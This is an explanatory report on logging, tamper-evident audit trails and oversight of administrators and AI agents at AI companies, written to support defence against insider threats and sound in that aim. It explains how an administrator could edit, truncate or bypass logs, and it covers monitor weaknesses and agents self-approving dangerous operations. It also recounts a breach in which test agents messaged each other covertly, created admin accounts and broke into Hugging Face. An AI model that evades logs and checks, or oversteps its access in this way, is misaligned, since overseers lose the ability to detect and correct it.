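Few researchers can use a real company's logs, so many rely on the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, a set of simulated logs from a fictional organisation. Its designers generated normal behaviour by random sampling, which Kantchelian and colleagues say makes innocent staff too predictable. A detector tested on it may therefore raise many more false alarms in a real company than it did in the test. Published false-alarm rates are already often around 1 per cent, which would mean 6,000 false alarms a day in the 3,000-person example.

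*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a comparison that supports the same conclusion. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on a newer simulated dataset. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with recall (the share of real cases found), and a perfect score is 1.

CERT covers logins, files, e-mail, web browsing and storage devices. It has no events like edits to a live training run or changes to a data filter, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector would catch a saboteur at an AI company.

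Researchers also make misconduct far more common in their tests than it is in practice. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on artificial system logs in which 1 per cent of entries came from insiders. The higher rate makes experiments practical, but precision measured on such a sample doesn't apply to a real log.

### Language models as reviewers

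Anthropic wants AI systems to search its central records for insiders. Language models have an advantage because they can read a chat message, a login and a file transfer together, but results from 2026 are mixed.

In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) had one model score short stretches of a CERT user's activity for risks such as unusual file access. A second model then read the scores in order and decided which stretches were malicious. The best combination found 94 per cent of the malicious stretches, and 49 per cent of the stretches it flagged were malicious.

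But 46 per cent of the sample was malicious, so flagging everything would have given a precision of 46 per cent. The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 86 per cent of the innocent stretches. These were hard cases because they came from the same insiders' records just before and after the misconduct. On a second dataset, which simulated an outside attack, the system did no better than chance. Both models were small by 2026 standards, so a leading model might do much better.

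Flynt's own test used larger models and a simulated company with three planted insiders. It scored ten models on only two of the insiders, because its main procedure required at least two warning signs and the third insider, a careless developer, produced only one. All ten models found both of the scored insiders. In an earlier period with no misconduct, each model wrongly referred between 1 and 39 of the 48 innocent staff for investigation.

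Eight of the ten models also accused a victim. An insider had tricked a colleague named Chris over the phone and then logged in to his account, so the suspicious login appeared under his name. The two models that cleared him, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, noticed that he was also working normally on his usual device that day. The test used only one small dataset, but any reviewer could make the same mistake if the log shows which account was used but not who used it.

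Tests with few harmless cases can't establish a low false-alarm rate. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models wrongly flagged between none and seven of 32 harmless cases. The best model also found all three attacks. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 9 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 32, and the company in the example needs a rate hundreds of times lower. A later version of *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a 2026 benchmark on which leading models failed badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints.

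A model may flag someone because of their role or personality rather than their behaviour. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained models on the CERT logs of innocent workers, then scored each later day by how badly the model predicted it. The text for each day included the worker's role and simulated personality as well as their behaviour. An insider's misconduct day outscored one of that person's normal days 68 per cent of the time when the score covered all the text and 85 per cent when it covered only behaviour, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

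Angdembay also tested the usual way of explaining these flags, which is to identify patterns inside the model that are more active on misconduct days. Removing the patterns made the model's predictions worse, but no more so on misconduct days than on normal ones. An analyst who receives such an explanation with an alert shouldn't treat it as evidence against the worker.

### Reconstruction with a suspect

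An investigation is much easier once there is a suspect, as Google found when it went back through Linwei Ding's uploads. One employee in the 3,000-person company takes 73,000 actions a year, so running the same detector on only that person's log entries raises about seven false alarms. If the suspect took all five malicious actions, 5 of about 12 alerts are real, or roughly 40 per cent. A tip from a colleague or a leaked file can therefore make a mediocre detector useful, provided the company has kept the entries.

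Reconstructing an attack from logs is still hard to automate. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on simulated attacks by outsiders, which were based on published reports and hidden in 16.4 million log records. The models searched the logs with three leads for each case, only one of them genuine. On average, they found enough evidence to establish 44 per cent of the attack actions that the logs could prove, but cited enough in their reports to establish only 25 per cent.

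Some of the difficulty arises because logs often split evidence of one action across several records. With every log available, 70 per cent of the provable actions needed at least two records to prove. For example, one record might show that process 4812 created a file, while another identifies the program running as process 4812.

The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers removed the network logs but kept those from individual machines, average coverage fell by less than two percentage points. But the reports no longer properly supported 36 per cent of the actions they had covered before, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. A company investigating a theft should therefore not rely on a single AI-written account, and should have someone check the log entries it cites. An insider's trail may also be harder to follow than an outsider's, because more of it looks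 like ordinary work.

### When a review finds nothing

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic reported a null result from the review of post-training data mentioned earlier. It no longer runs the review routinely because existing checks were already catching everything the review found. A recent re-run also flagged nothing.

This review examined data, not what administrators did, so it bears only indirectly on logs. It does suggest that Anthropic's existing checks catch the common problems this method can find, which is a sensible reason to spend the effort elsewhere.

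A clean sample is much weaker evidence against rare problems. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen items and find no problems, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than roughly 3/*n* of all items are bad. Anthropic didn't give its sample size. A clean sample of 3,000 would rule out, with that confidence, a problem that affected more than one item in 1,000, provided the reviewers could recognise it. But 250 documents may be enough for a backdoor, and if someone hid them among 10 million others, a sample of 3,000 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of containing any.

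A company can test how far to trust a review that finds nothing by planting cases the reviewers don't know about. For a data review, these could be documents that plainly break the rules. For a log review, a trusted employee could read a checkpoint without a ticket and see how long it takes for anyone to call. If reviewers miss half the planted cases, the company shouldn't be reassured when they find no real ones.

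Ending a routine review also weakens deterrence, whatever the review was finding, because insiders learn that nobody is checking regularly. Occasional unannounced runs, like Anthropic's re-run, keep some of the deterrent with less effort.

### Who should do the reviewing

An administrator shouldn't decide whether an alert about her own actions is harmless. Reviewers still need her explanation, since she may be the only person who knows why a job needed an unusual permission, but someone who doesn't report to her should check it.

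Security staff are the natural choice to handle daily alerts because they know the systems and can cut off an account within minutes. But they often hold administrative rights themselves, and they may report to the same executives as the engineers they watch, so they are badly placed to question a senior leader.

An internal audit function, which checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board, is better placed to do that. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes logging and access controls in what such a team should examine. Auditors would test whether the logs capture the relevant actions, whether staff can act on the alerts, and whether the response team can contain a real problem. Reading the policies isn't enough. Before its 2017 breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks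 and incident procedures but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

Internal audit is too slow to stop a theft. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, while copying a 1-terabyte model can take 13 minutes. Internal audit is useful for checking whether the security team's reviews work and for examining people whom that team can't easily challenge.

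Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A fully in-house team can read sensitive logs without sending them outside the company, but outsiders may suspect it of going easy on its own employer. Outsourcing looks more independent but requires sharing more company secrets. Staff who move into audit from engineering should wait before auditing controls they helped build.

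AI developers may have little of this in place. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that existing assurance covered developers' organisational controls rather than their models and security certificates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but lets them decide how. Reporting to the board also helps less if the founder under review dominates the board.

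### Whether monitoring deters people

A hospital trial provides some direct evidence that people behave differently when they know someone has noticed what they did. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 staff at a large US medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission in the first seven months of 2018. On the night of the access, the centre e-mailed 219 of them to say that it had identified the access as a privacy violation. The other 225 heard nothing, and nobody faced discipline until the trial ended.

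Only 2 per cent of the warned staff did it again, compared with 40 per cent of the others. This is a large effect for one e-mail. One author worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring.

The trial also shows the value of a narrow rule. The hospital knew who was treating each patient, so it could flag anyone else who opened the record, and it later confirmed that every flagged access was a breach. It also helped that snooping on patient records is much more common than stealing model weights.

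All 444 people had broken the rules while the monitoring system was already running. The trial therefore measured the effect of being caught, and provides no evidence that an unannounced log prevents a first offence. Nearly all the repeat offences, 313 of 326, involved a patient whose record the same person had already opened, which looks more like curiosity about an acquaintance than organised theft. A warning after the first offence would come too late to stop someone who needs only one copy of a model.

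Evidence about first offences is thinner. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment more certain or more severe were more likely to say they would follow the rules, though people don't always do what they say in a survey. Computer monitoring affected how strongly the perceived certainty of punishment was linked to their answers.

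Even a weak deterrent could be worth paying for when the possible loss is large. If telling staff about the log cut the yearly chance of a $500 million theft from 0.1 per cent to 0.09 per cent, the expected saving would be $50,000 a year, about 800 times the $60 cost of recording every checkpoint read in the earlier example. Warning staff does much less to deter an outsider using a stolen password, who won't be questioned about the log entry.

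## Whether administrators can alter the log, and who should hold it

Telling staff about a log won't deter an administrator who can delete her own entries. The people with the most control over a company's systems often run its logging too, and an intruder who takes over an administrator's account gets the same access. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues how attackers behave in real intrusions, lists deleting and disabling logs among their techniques. xAI alleges that an insider, its former engineer Xuechen Li, deleted system logs before he left.

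A company can make its log hard to alter, or make alterations easy to detect. Neither is enough if the chief executive wants entries deleted, so the company also has to decide who else should hold a copy.

### Separate administrators and locked storage

The AU-9 control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires organisations to protect log entries and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion. It is separate from the controls for choosing which events to log. Under NIST's moderate and high baselines, only a chosen subset of privileged users may manage logging. The high baseline also requires organisations to copy entries to a physically separate system and protect them with cryptography.

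Suppose the engineer who copied a checkpoint in the earlier example also runs the log store. A company could keep her away from the entries about her in four steps:

1. The storage service sends each entry to a second log store as soon as it creates the entry.
2. A team with no rights on the training cluster runs the second store, and the engineer has no account there.
3. The service account that delivers entries can add them but can't change or delete them.
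4. Deleting anything early requires approval from two people in different teams.

NIST lets the organisation decide how often to copy log entries. A nightly copy gives the engineer up to a day to edit an entry before it is copied, while a service that sends each entry immediately leaves her only seconds.

The team that runs the second store could still alter it. Write-once storage limits this by blocking any change to a file until a set date. In the strictest mode of AWS's version, not even the account's top-level administrator can delete a file early, though the protection ends if the account is deleted. A looser mode lets people with a special permission override the lock.

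An outside auditor has to trust that the company chose the strict mode and kept it on. When presenting *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) objected that the security of write-only appliances "depends on correct operation". They wanted a log's operator to be able to prove that nobody had changed it.

### Linking each entry to the one before

Most such proofs rely on hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used version called SHA-256. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

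*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry, *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Suppose *m*₁ records the engineer giving herself access, *m*₂ records her download, and *m*₃ records her restoring the old policy. If she edits *m*₂ to name a harmless file, *h*₂ no longer matches it. If she corrects *h*₂, *h*₃ no longer matches, because it was computed from the original *h*₂.

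But she can correct *h*₃ as well. Anyone can compute a hash, so an administrator who controls the whole log can rewrite it from *m*₂ onwards and leave no mismatch. An auditor will catch her only if someone outside her reach has kept the original *h*₃. Because the log is chained, this person needs to keep only 32 bytes instead of a full copy.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a simulated log of 10,000 entries. They edited or deleted entries at ten places. A plain hash chain exposed nine of the ten changes but missed the one to the final entry, because no later fingerprint depended on it. They then recorded rival versions of the log, each with consistent fingerprints. The chain exposed none of these, but comparing them with fingerprints the researchers had already published elsewhere exposed them all. These results follow from how the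 chain works, so they are better as an illustration than as evidence about real attacks.

### Keys that change with every entry

Cryptographers first tried to protect logs without having an outside party hold regular fingerprints of them. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, which means that an intruder who takes over a machine can't alter the entries the machine wrote before the takeover without an auditor noticing. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a method that achieves this with little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

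In simplified form, the machine and a trusted auditor start with the same secret key, *k*₁. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute a tag that nobody can produce without that key. It then replaces the key with a hash of itself, *k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ), and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 1,000 finds only *k*₁₀₀₀. Nobody can reverse the hash function, so she can't recover *k*₉₉₉ or forge a tag for entry 999. The auditor can compute each key in turn from *k*₁ and check every tag.

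The intruder can write anything from entry 1,000 onwards. An administrator with root access from the start has a bigger advantage, because she could save an early key before the machine erases it. Forward integrity therefore works much better against outsiders with stolen credentials than against the people who set up the machine. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the logger may be dishonest from the start.

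An ordinary recorder puts new entries in a queue, so an intruder who gains root quickly may reach the entries about the break-in before the system protects them. Nitro, a recent recorder built by Zhao and colleagues, computes the tag at the moment of the action and immediately overwrites the key. It also encrypts the tags it stores so that an attacker can't delete the latest entries and put back an older tag that matches what is left.

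Designs also differ in how precisely an auditor can locate a change. QuickLog2 computes one tag for a whole batch, so an auditor can tell that someone altered the batch but not which entry they changed. An older system, KennyLoggings, tags every entry but needs 5 per cent more storage and 40 per cent more running time. Nitro keeps one running tag and periodically saves an encrypted copy of it, which lets an auditor narrow down where the alteration happened.

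Special hardware can prevent alteration instead of only exposing it. NoDrop uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds new entries. HardLog and OmniLog send each entry to an external device with storage that nobody can rewrite, and the system waits until the entry arrives. According to Zhao and colleagues, the waiting adds substantial overhead and the equipment is impractical for general-purpose or cloud machines. An AI developer that buys its own servers may find the equipment easier to use, at least on the few servers that hold the model weights.

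### Thirty hashes for a billion entries

To check an old entry in a hash chain against the latest fingerprint, an auditor has to work through everything that came after it. In a log of a billion entries, the auditor could have to process 32 gigabytes of fingerprints to check the record of one download.

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the layout. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

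Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor who already holds the root wants to check entry 3. The operator sends her entry 3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches her root, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it.

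The proof needs one hash for each layer of the tree, which is log₂ *N*, rounded up, for a log of *N* entries. That is 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a billion entries and 36 hashes (1,152 bytes) for the 48 billion entries from the earlier training run. When Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on a real log of 80 million events, its proof took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

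An auditor also needs a consistency proof, which shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. If the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today, yesterday's root is the hash of the left half of today's tree. The operator sends the hash of the right half, and the auditor combines it with yesterday's root to get today's. If someone has removed entry 3, the left half is different, and the operator can't find a value for the right half that produces today's root.

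In Crosby and Wallach's design, each system that adds an entry receives a signed commitment to the log so far and passes it directly to the auditors. The auditors compare these commitments because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show them to different auditors. This protects the log only if at least one auditor is honest and someone runs the checks.

The same design lets the operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. This partly resolves the apparent conflict between a permanent log and privacy rules on how long a company may keep records of its staff.

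### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof can't show that every action reached the log. If an engineer copies a checkpoint from a node's local disk and nothing on the node records it, the log will still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fundamental boundary of software-based audit. As future work, they suggest routing every action through a program in protected hardware, which could give outsiders evidence that the program is the published version. Nobody could then bypass logging just by changing its settings.

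A simpler precaution is to have each recorder send a short entry every minute, even when nothing has happened. If someone switches the recorder off, the log will then have a visible gap. This doesn't help if they leave it running and take only actions it doesn't record.

An administrator can also remove the end of the log. If the last root held outside the company covers entries up to 14:00, she can delete everything after that and continue the log from there, and all later proofs will be valid. How much she can hide depends on how often a root is published outside the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost of publishing roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. They assumed one entry a second and a low-cost blockchain.

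| Entries between roots | Longest stretch she could remove | Cost per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 |

An administrator could copy a 1-terabyte model in about 13 minutes over an uncapped connection. That leaves time to delete the evidence if the log produces a root hash every 17 minutes, but not if it produces one every 100 seconds.

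Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that one is worth using when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral keeper for the log. A company that already has an outside auditor can email the auditor a root every minute. At 32 bytes each, the roots would total about 17 megabytes a year.

### Signed tokens at Anthropic

Anthropic signs its internal token traffic, which is a related check on what models produce. A signature generally lets the receiving system confirm where the tokens came from and that nobody has altered them since. Anthropic now calls the wider project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks several methods could give enough assurance.

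Checking that outputs come from the right weights could expose an administrator who secretly replaced the model in service, even if the log had no entry for it. This check would work only if the administrator controlled neither the signing keys nor the program that checks the signatures, and Anthropic's public roadmap doesn't explain who controls them.

The signing caught one harmless fault, which is little evidence that it would catch an attacker trying to avoid detection. But the project does weaken the objection that administrators' log entries are too numerous to sign, since a company that can sign every token its models exchange internally can surely sign a few million log entries a year.

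### When an executive is a suspect

Giving the log to a different team works because that team answers to different managers. But both teams' managers answer to the chief executive, who can order the teams to cooperate, replace anyone who refuses, or shorten the time the company keeps log entries. If the log is meant to record executives' misconduct too, someone outside the company must also hold it.

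Anthropic accepts part of this argument when it recommends that controls bind even a company's chief executive. It wants to prevent insiders with the highest level of access from using AI to help cause a catastrophe, and it expects this to require limits on everyone's ability to get around an internal usage policy.

The recommendation covers only the use of models, and a company could satisfy it with "controls and/or monitoring", so it doesn't strictly require a log that executives can't alter. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it promises to stay in line with them in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Its plan for its own central logs doesn't name anyone outside the company to hold them.

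The outside review that Anthropic promises for that plan may not cover the logs either. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the company's Risk Report and some answers to follow-up questions, but the policy doesn't mention giving them the raw logs. They have 30 days to comment. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors, must approve them.

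The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy also have the final say on whether a Risk Report is adequate before the board sees it. So an executive whom the monitoring should cover approves the account of how well it works. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously, so a false account would carry some risk of exposure. But few of those employees could tell whether someone had removed an entry from the log.

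Giving the roots to a committee of independent directors would be an easy improvement and would keep the log inside the company. This is probably enough only where the directors can, in practice, dismiss the chief executive.

### How much auditors and regulators can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for outside access. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which gives auditors more access than the last and justifies more confidence in their findings. The cost estimates are very rough.

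| Level | What the auditor can examine | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Written statements, interviews and the model's responses | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, and any system or process | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
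| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across all the infrastructure, with inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-2, auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they can't detect prolonged concealment. They would probably miss an executive having entries removed from the log. AAL-3 would catch most concealment, but not sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself. Only AAL-4 fully covers that case, and Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible today. They guess it might be ready by late 2027 if developers and funders begin investing heavily soon.

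A company can protect its own administrative log without waiting for AAL-4. Much of the difficulty of AAL-4 comes from having to verify hardware, training data and every use of computing power at once. Sending a root to an auditor every minute needs only techniques engineers have used for years.

Embedded evaluators could in principle open the raw logs. Anthropic promises them deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get, but its roadmap doesn't mention administrative logs. Anthropic set a deadline of December 15, 2026 for proposing who should pay such evaluators, what access they need, and how to protect their independence. Evaluators who depend on a company for their income may hesitate to ask for the chief executive's log entries. For AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues want the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

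The outside inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face's systems indicates what companies accept in practice. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The incident also fell outside California's mandatory reporting rules for AI developers, which cover a narrow set of critical safety incidents. Investigators under these limits can learn a good deal about what happened, but they can't easily establish that the records they received were complete.

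Goyal and colleagues also measured how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model, from more queries, and from more computing power. In some of their tests, more of one could make up for less of another. They didn't include logs, although they say the method could extend to them. No amount of access to a model would make up for a missing log of who copied its weights, because querying the model can't reveal who did it.

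Laws may give outsiders more power. An Illinois audit requirement takes effect in 2028, but an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework could complete the audit without opening an access log. The requirement will therefore help detect altered logs only if auditors can demand raw entries and have independent evidence to check them against.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider of general-purpose models is complying. Article 92 lets it evaluate the models. Because Article 55 imposes a cybersecurity duty, the Commission could probably ask who had read the weights. But the company would answer after the event, and neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires it to have kept log entries in a form that reveals alterations.

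### Cloud providers as keepers and suspects

When a company rents its machines from a big cloud provider, the provider already holds part of the company's log. No one at the company, including its chief executive, can edit the provider's built-in records of configuration changes.

This protection weakens as AI developers move to their own data centres, as Anthropic is beginning to do. A company that uses its own hardware runs the lowest layers of the system itself, and no provider keeps a separate history of its administrators' actions. The company would have to arrange a substitute, for example by sending roots to an auditor from the first day.

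The provider's own staff are a separate problem. Google's Access Transparency log includes a reason for each access by its staff. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or refuse an engineer's request to see its data during support work. Both help against a curious or careless employee, but much less if the provider itself wants to hide something.

AWS relies more on prevention. It says its Nitro servers give its staff no way to reach customers' data, and NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Critics reply that people with unlimited physical access to a running machine have often found ways around such protections. An attack on the hardware wouldn't go through the provider's normal tools, so an access log would probably miss it.

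It isn't always clear whether a company's security promises cover these people. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard and defined them by their access to systems that process the weights. Read literally, that definition could include managers at a cloud provider who never had permission to see the weights.

Some providers also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to AI developers while building its own models. In these cases, neither side should keep the log alone. Each could regularly send the other a root of its own entries, so that if either later rewrote its history, the other could prove it.

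### Holding hashes without contents

The usual objection to outside copies is that they spread secrets. Even short log entries contain network addresses and the names of accounts, projects and unreleased models, which a thief could use to find targets inside the company. Each additional organisation that holds a copy is another that someone could break into or a court could order to hand over its files.

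An outside keeper can avoid most of this by holding only hashes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hashing snapshots of a machine's memory at random moments during a training run and keeping the hashes in secure hardware. The developer would reveal the snapshots only during an audit, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The paper also suggests keeping full logs on site until an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or giving regulators access after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable.

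Hashes of individual entries can still leak information if the entries are predictable. Suppose an entry contains only an account, a checkpoint and a time. With 3,000 accounts, 500 checkpoints and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 130 billion possible entries. A modern graphics processor could hash all of them within minutes and find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, or by giving the keeper only the roots.

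In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each log entry has its own encryption key. If an auditor needs three entries out of a thousand during an investigation, the company can hand over only those three keys. Keeping the other entries unreadable depends on the company's cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

An auditor could also read sensitive logs without taking them away. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where small teams examine confidential files in isolated rooms and stay out of any decision that the information might influence. They also mention that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested protected hardware that shields both sides' secrets, though so far only on small systems outside normal use.

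If the company destroys the entries, whoever keeps the hashes could still prove that the entries had existed, but nobody could find out what was in them. An executive might well prefer an unexplained gap in the log to evidence of theft. To guard against this, the company could give one outsider an encrypted copy of the entries and another outsider the key, so that neither could read them alone. At 1.5 kilobytes per entry, a year of the 50,000 permission changes and 20 million checkpoint reads in the earlier examples would take up about 30 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

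## AI agents with administrative access

Most of the administrators in the examples so far have been people, so investigators could usually trace the account named in a log entry to a person in one step. When an AI agent issues the commands, this may take four or five steps. Agents can also produce far more entries than people do, and investigators trying to work out why an agent acted don't have the usual clues, such as debts or a grievance.

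### From an engineer to a service account

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a model's test scores fell. The agent starts a sub-agent (a second agent that handles part of the task) to compare the last two checkpoints. The sub-agent submits a job to the cluster, and the job reads both checkpoints using a service account called `eval-runner`.

The storage log then shows that `eval-runner` read two checkpoints, but hundreds of other jobs may have used that account the same day. To trace the reads to the engineer, an investigator has to find the job, the sub-agent that submitted it, the agent that started the sub-agent, and the original request. These records are probably in different systems, and the investigator can't trace the reads past the first record that doesn't show where its instruction came from.

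| Field | Contents in this example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | The engineer | Who has to explain the action |
| Agent and model version | The sub-agent's run number and the exact model behind it | Which other runs might do the same thing |
| Task | The request to explain the scores | Whether the action fits the job |
| Delegation | The entry in which the agent started the sub-agent, and the rights it passed on | Where the instruction came from |
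| Approval | The approver, and the two checkpoints the approval covers | Whether anyone allowed this particular read |
| Credential | A short-lived one issued for this run alone | Which storage entries belong to the run |

The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues logs most of these fields, along with the documents the agent had consulted, in case one contained a malicious instruction. On simulated workloads, all the entries returned by a query on the delegation field were relevant, compared with fewer than 8 per cent of the results of a plain text search.

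The system that launches the agent should fill in the fields for the person, the task and the model version, because an agent could enter anything in a field it controls. If an agent does something nobody asked for, investigators can use the person field to see whom to call first, though that person may have done nothing wrong.

Approvals need particular care because agents can approve one another's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a test in which three leading models were told to get approval before doing anything dangerous. If an agent is assumed to grant its own requests for confirmation, the models let through 78 per cent of the dangerous operations. The paper's alternative is a separate program that checks each action and makes each approval valid only once and only for the exact file that will run. A log entry should therefore include a hash of what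 the approver saw and show whether the approval had already been used.

International guidance supports this approach in general terms. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of them from leading AI developers, set out ten non-binding principles for managing agents. These include auditability and traceable identity. A company could meet the first with a complete log of what `eval-runner` does and still fail the second. The contributors consider practices for multi-agent systems less mature than the rest, and they note that no single company can make agents reliable and secure.

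### 259 million entries a day

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. Assuming each agent issues one command every ten seconds, they produce 3,000 log entries a second, or about 259 million a day. By comparison, the 3,000 staff in the earlier example took 600,000 privileged actions a day.

Storage is affordable, since delivery and indexing cost about $550 a day at the AWS prices used earlier. But a detector that flags 0.01 per cent of innocent actions would raise about 26,000 false alarms a day, far too many for people to check.

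Most of these commands would be routine, such as opening a source file or running a test. If one in 1,000 were privileged, the company would have to record 259,000 a day under its always-on rule, and could keep records of the rest for a shorter time. A company can also record an agent's commands more fully than an engineer's, because an agent doesn't need privacy. But the entries name the engineer who set the task, so European data protection law still applies.

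A log can also lose entries when many agents write to it at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a direct test in which entries disappeared when several programs wrote to the log simultaneously. The log captured every stage of every action when actions ran one at a time: the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing entry.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
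|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | None |
| 4 | 21.93% | None |
| 8 | 31.32% | None |

The fix makes each program lock the file, write its entry in one piece, and wait until the entry is on disk. Writing an entry then takes about 4.5 times as long. The test also produced 12 damaged lines, which the log-reading software skipped without warning. Unless someone counts such lines separately, nobody finds out that the log is incomplete.

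The system looks up an approval in the log before it acts, so slow searches were another problem. With 50,000 lines in the log, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds. At 3,000 entries a second, a log reaches that length in 17 seconds. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut the time for a new approval to under a millisecond, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

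These percentages come from one author's prototype on a single computer and don't transfer to a large company's logging service, which would presumably handle simultaneous writers better. But a company that tests its own recorder should have thousands of agents write to it at once, because a test with one agent would have found nothing wrong with this prototype.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

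The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents misusing access. It began in a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI's staff and systems had detected signs of trouble well before the breach. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff or monitoring systems noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents leaving each other messages in a shared software store, and unauthorised internet access | None described |
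| June 27 | An agent probing the internal network | Responders traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An outage of the software store, caused by agents' heavy use | Responders found an unauthorised user and altered settings, and took the store offline; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual calls to identity systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

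Three of the four warnings came before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. More logging might not have helped, because responders had already connected the activity to the right test and to the agents' message board in June. But the people leading incident response still didn't understand the board's significance in early July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

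The agents also created two accounts with administrator rights on June 26. OpenAI can now date both to the minute, so some record existed, but it says responders found unauthorised access of this kind only on July 5, after the outage. Creating an administrator is a permission change and should always be logged. The agents created these accounts in a supporting service that supplied software packages, and a company could easily overlook such a service when deciding what to log. An immediate alert on new administrators would have been more useful than a log entry alone.

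With a register of agent incidents, a responder on July 5 could have read the May and June entries together and might have connected the early warnings. In July, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What investigators could reconstruct

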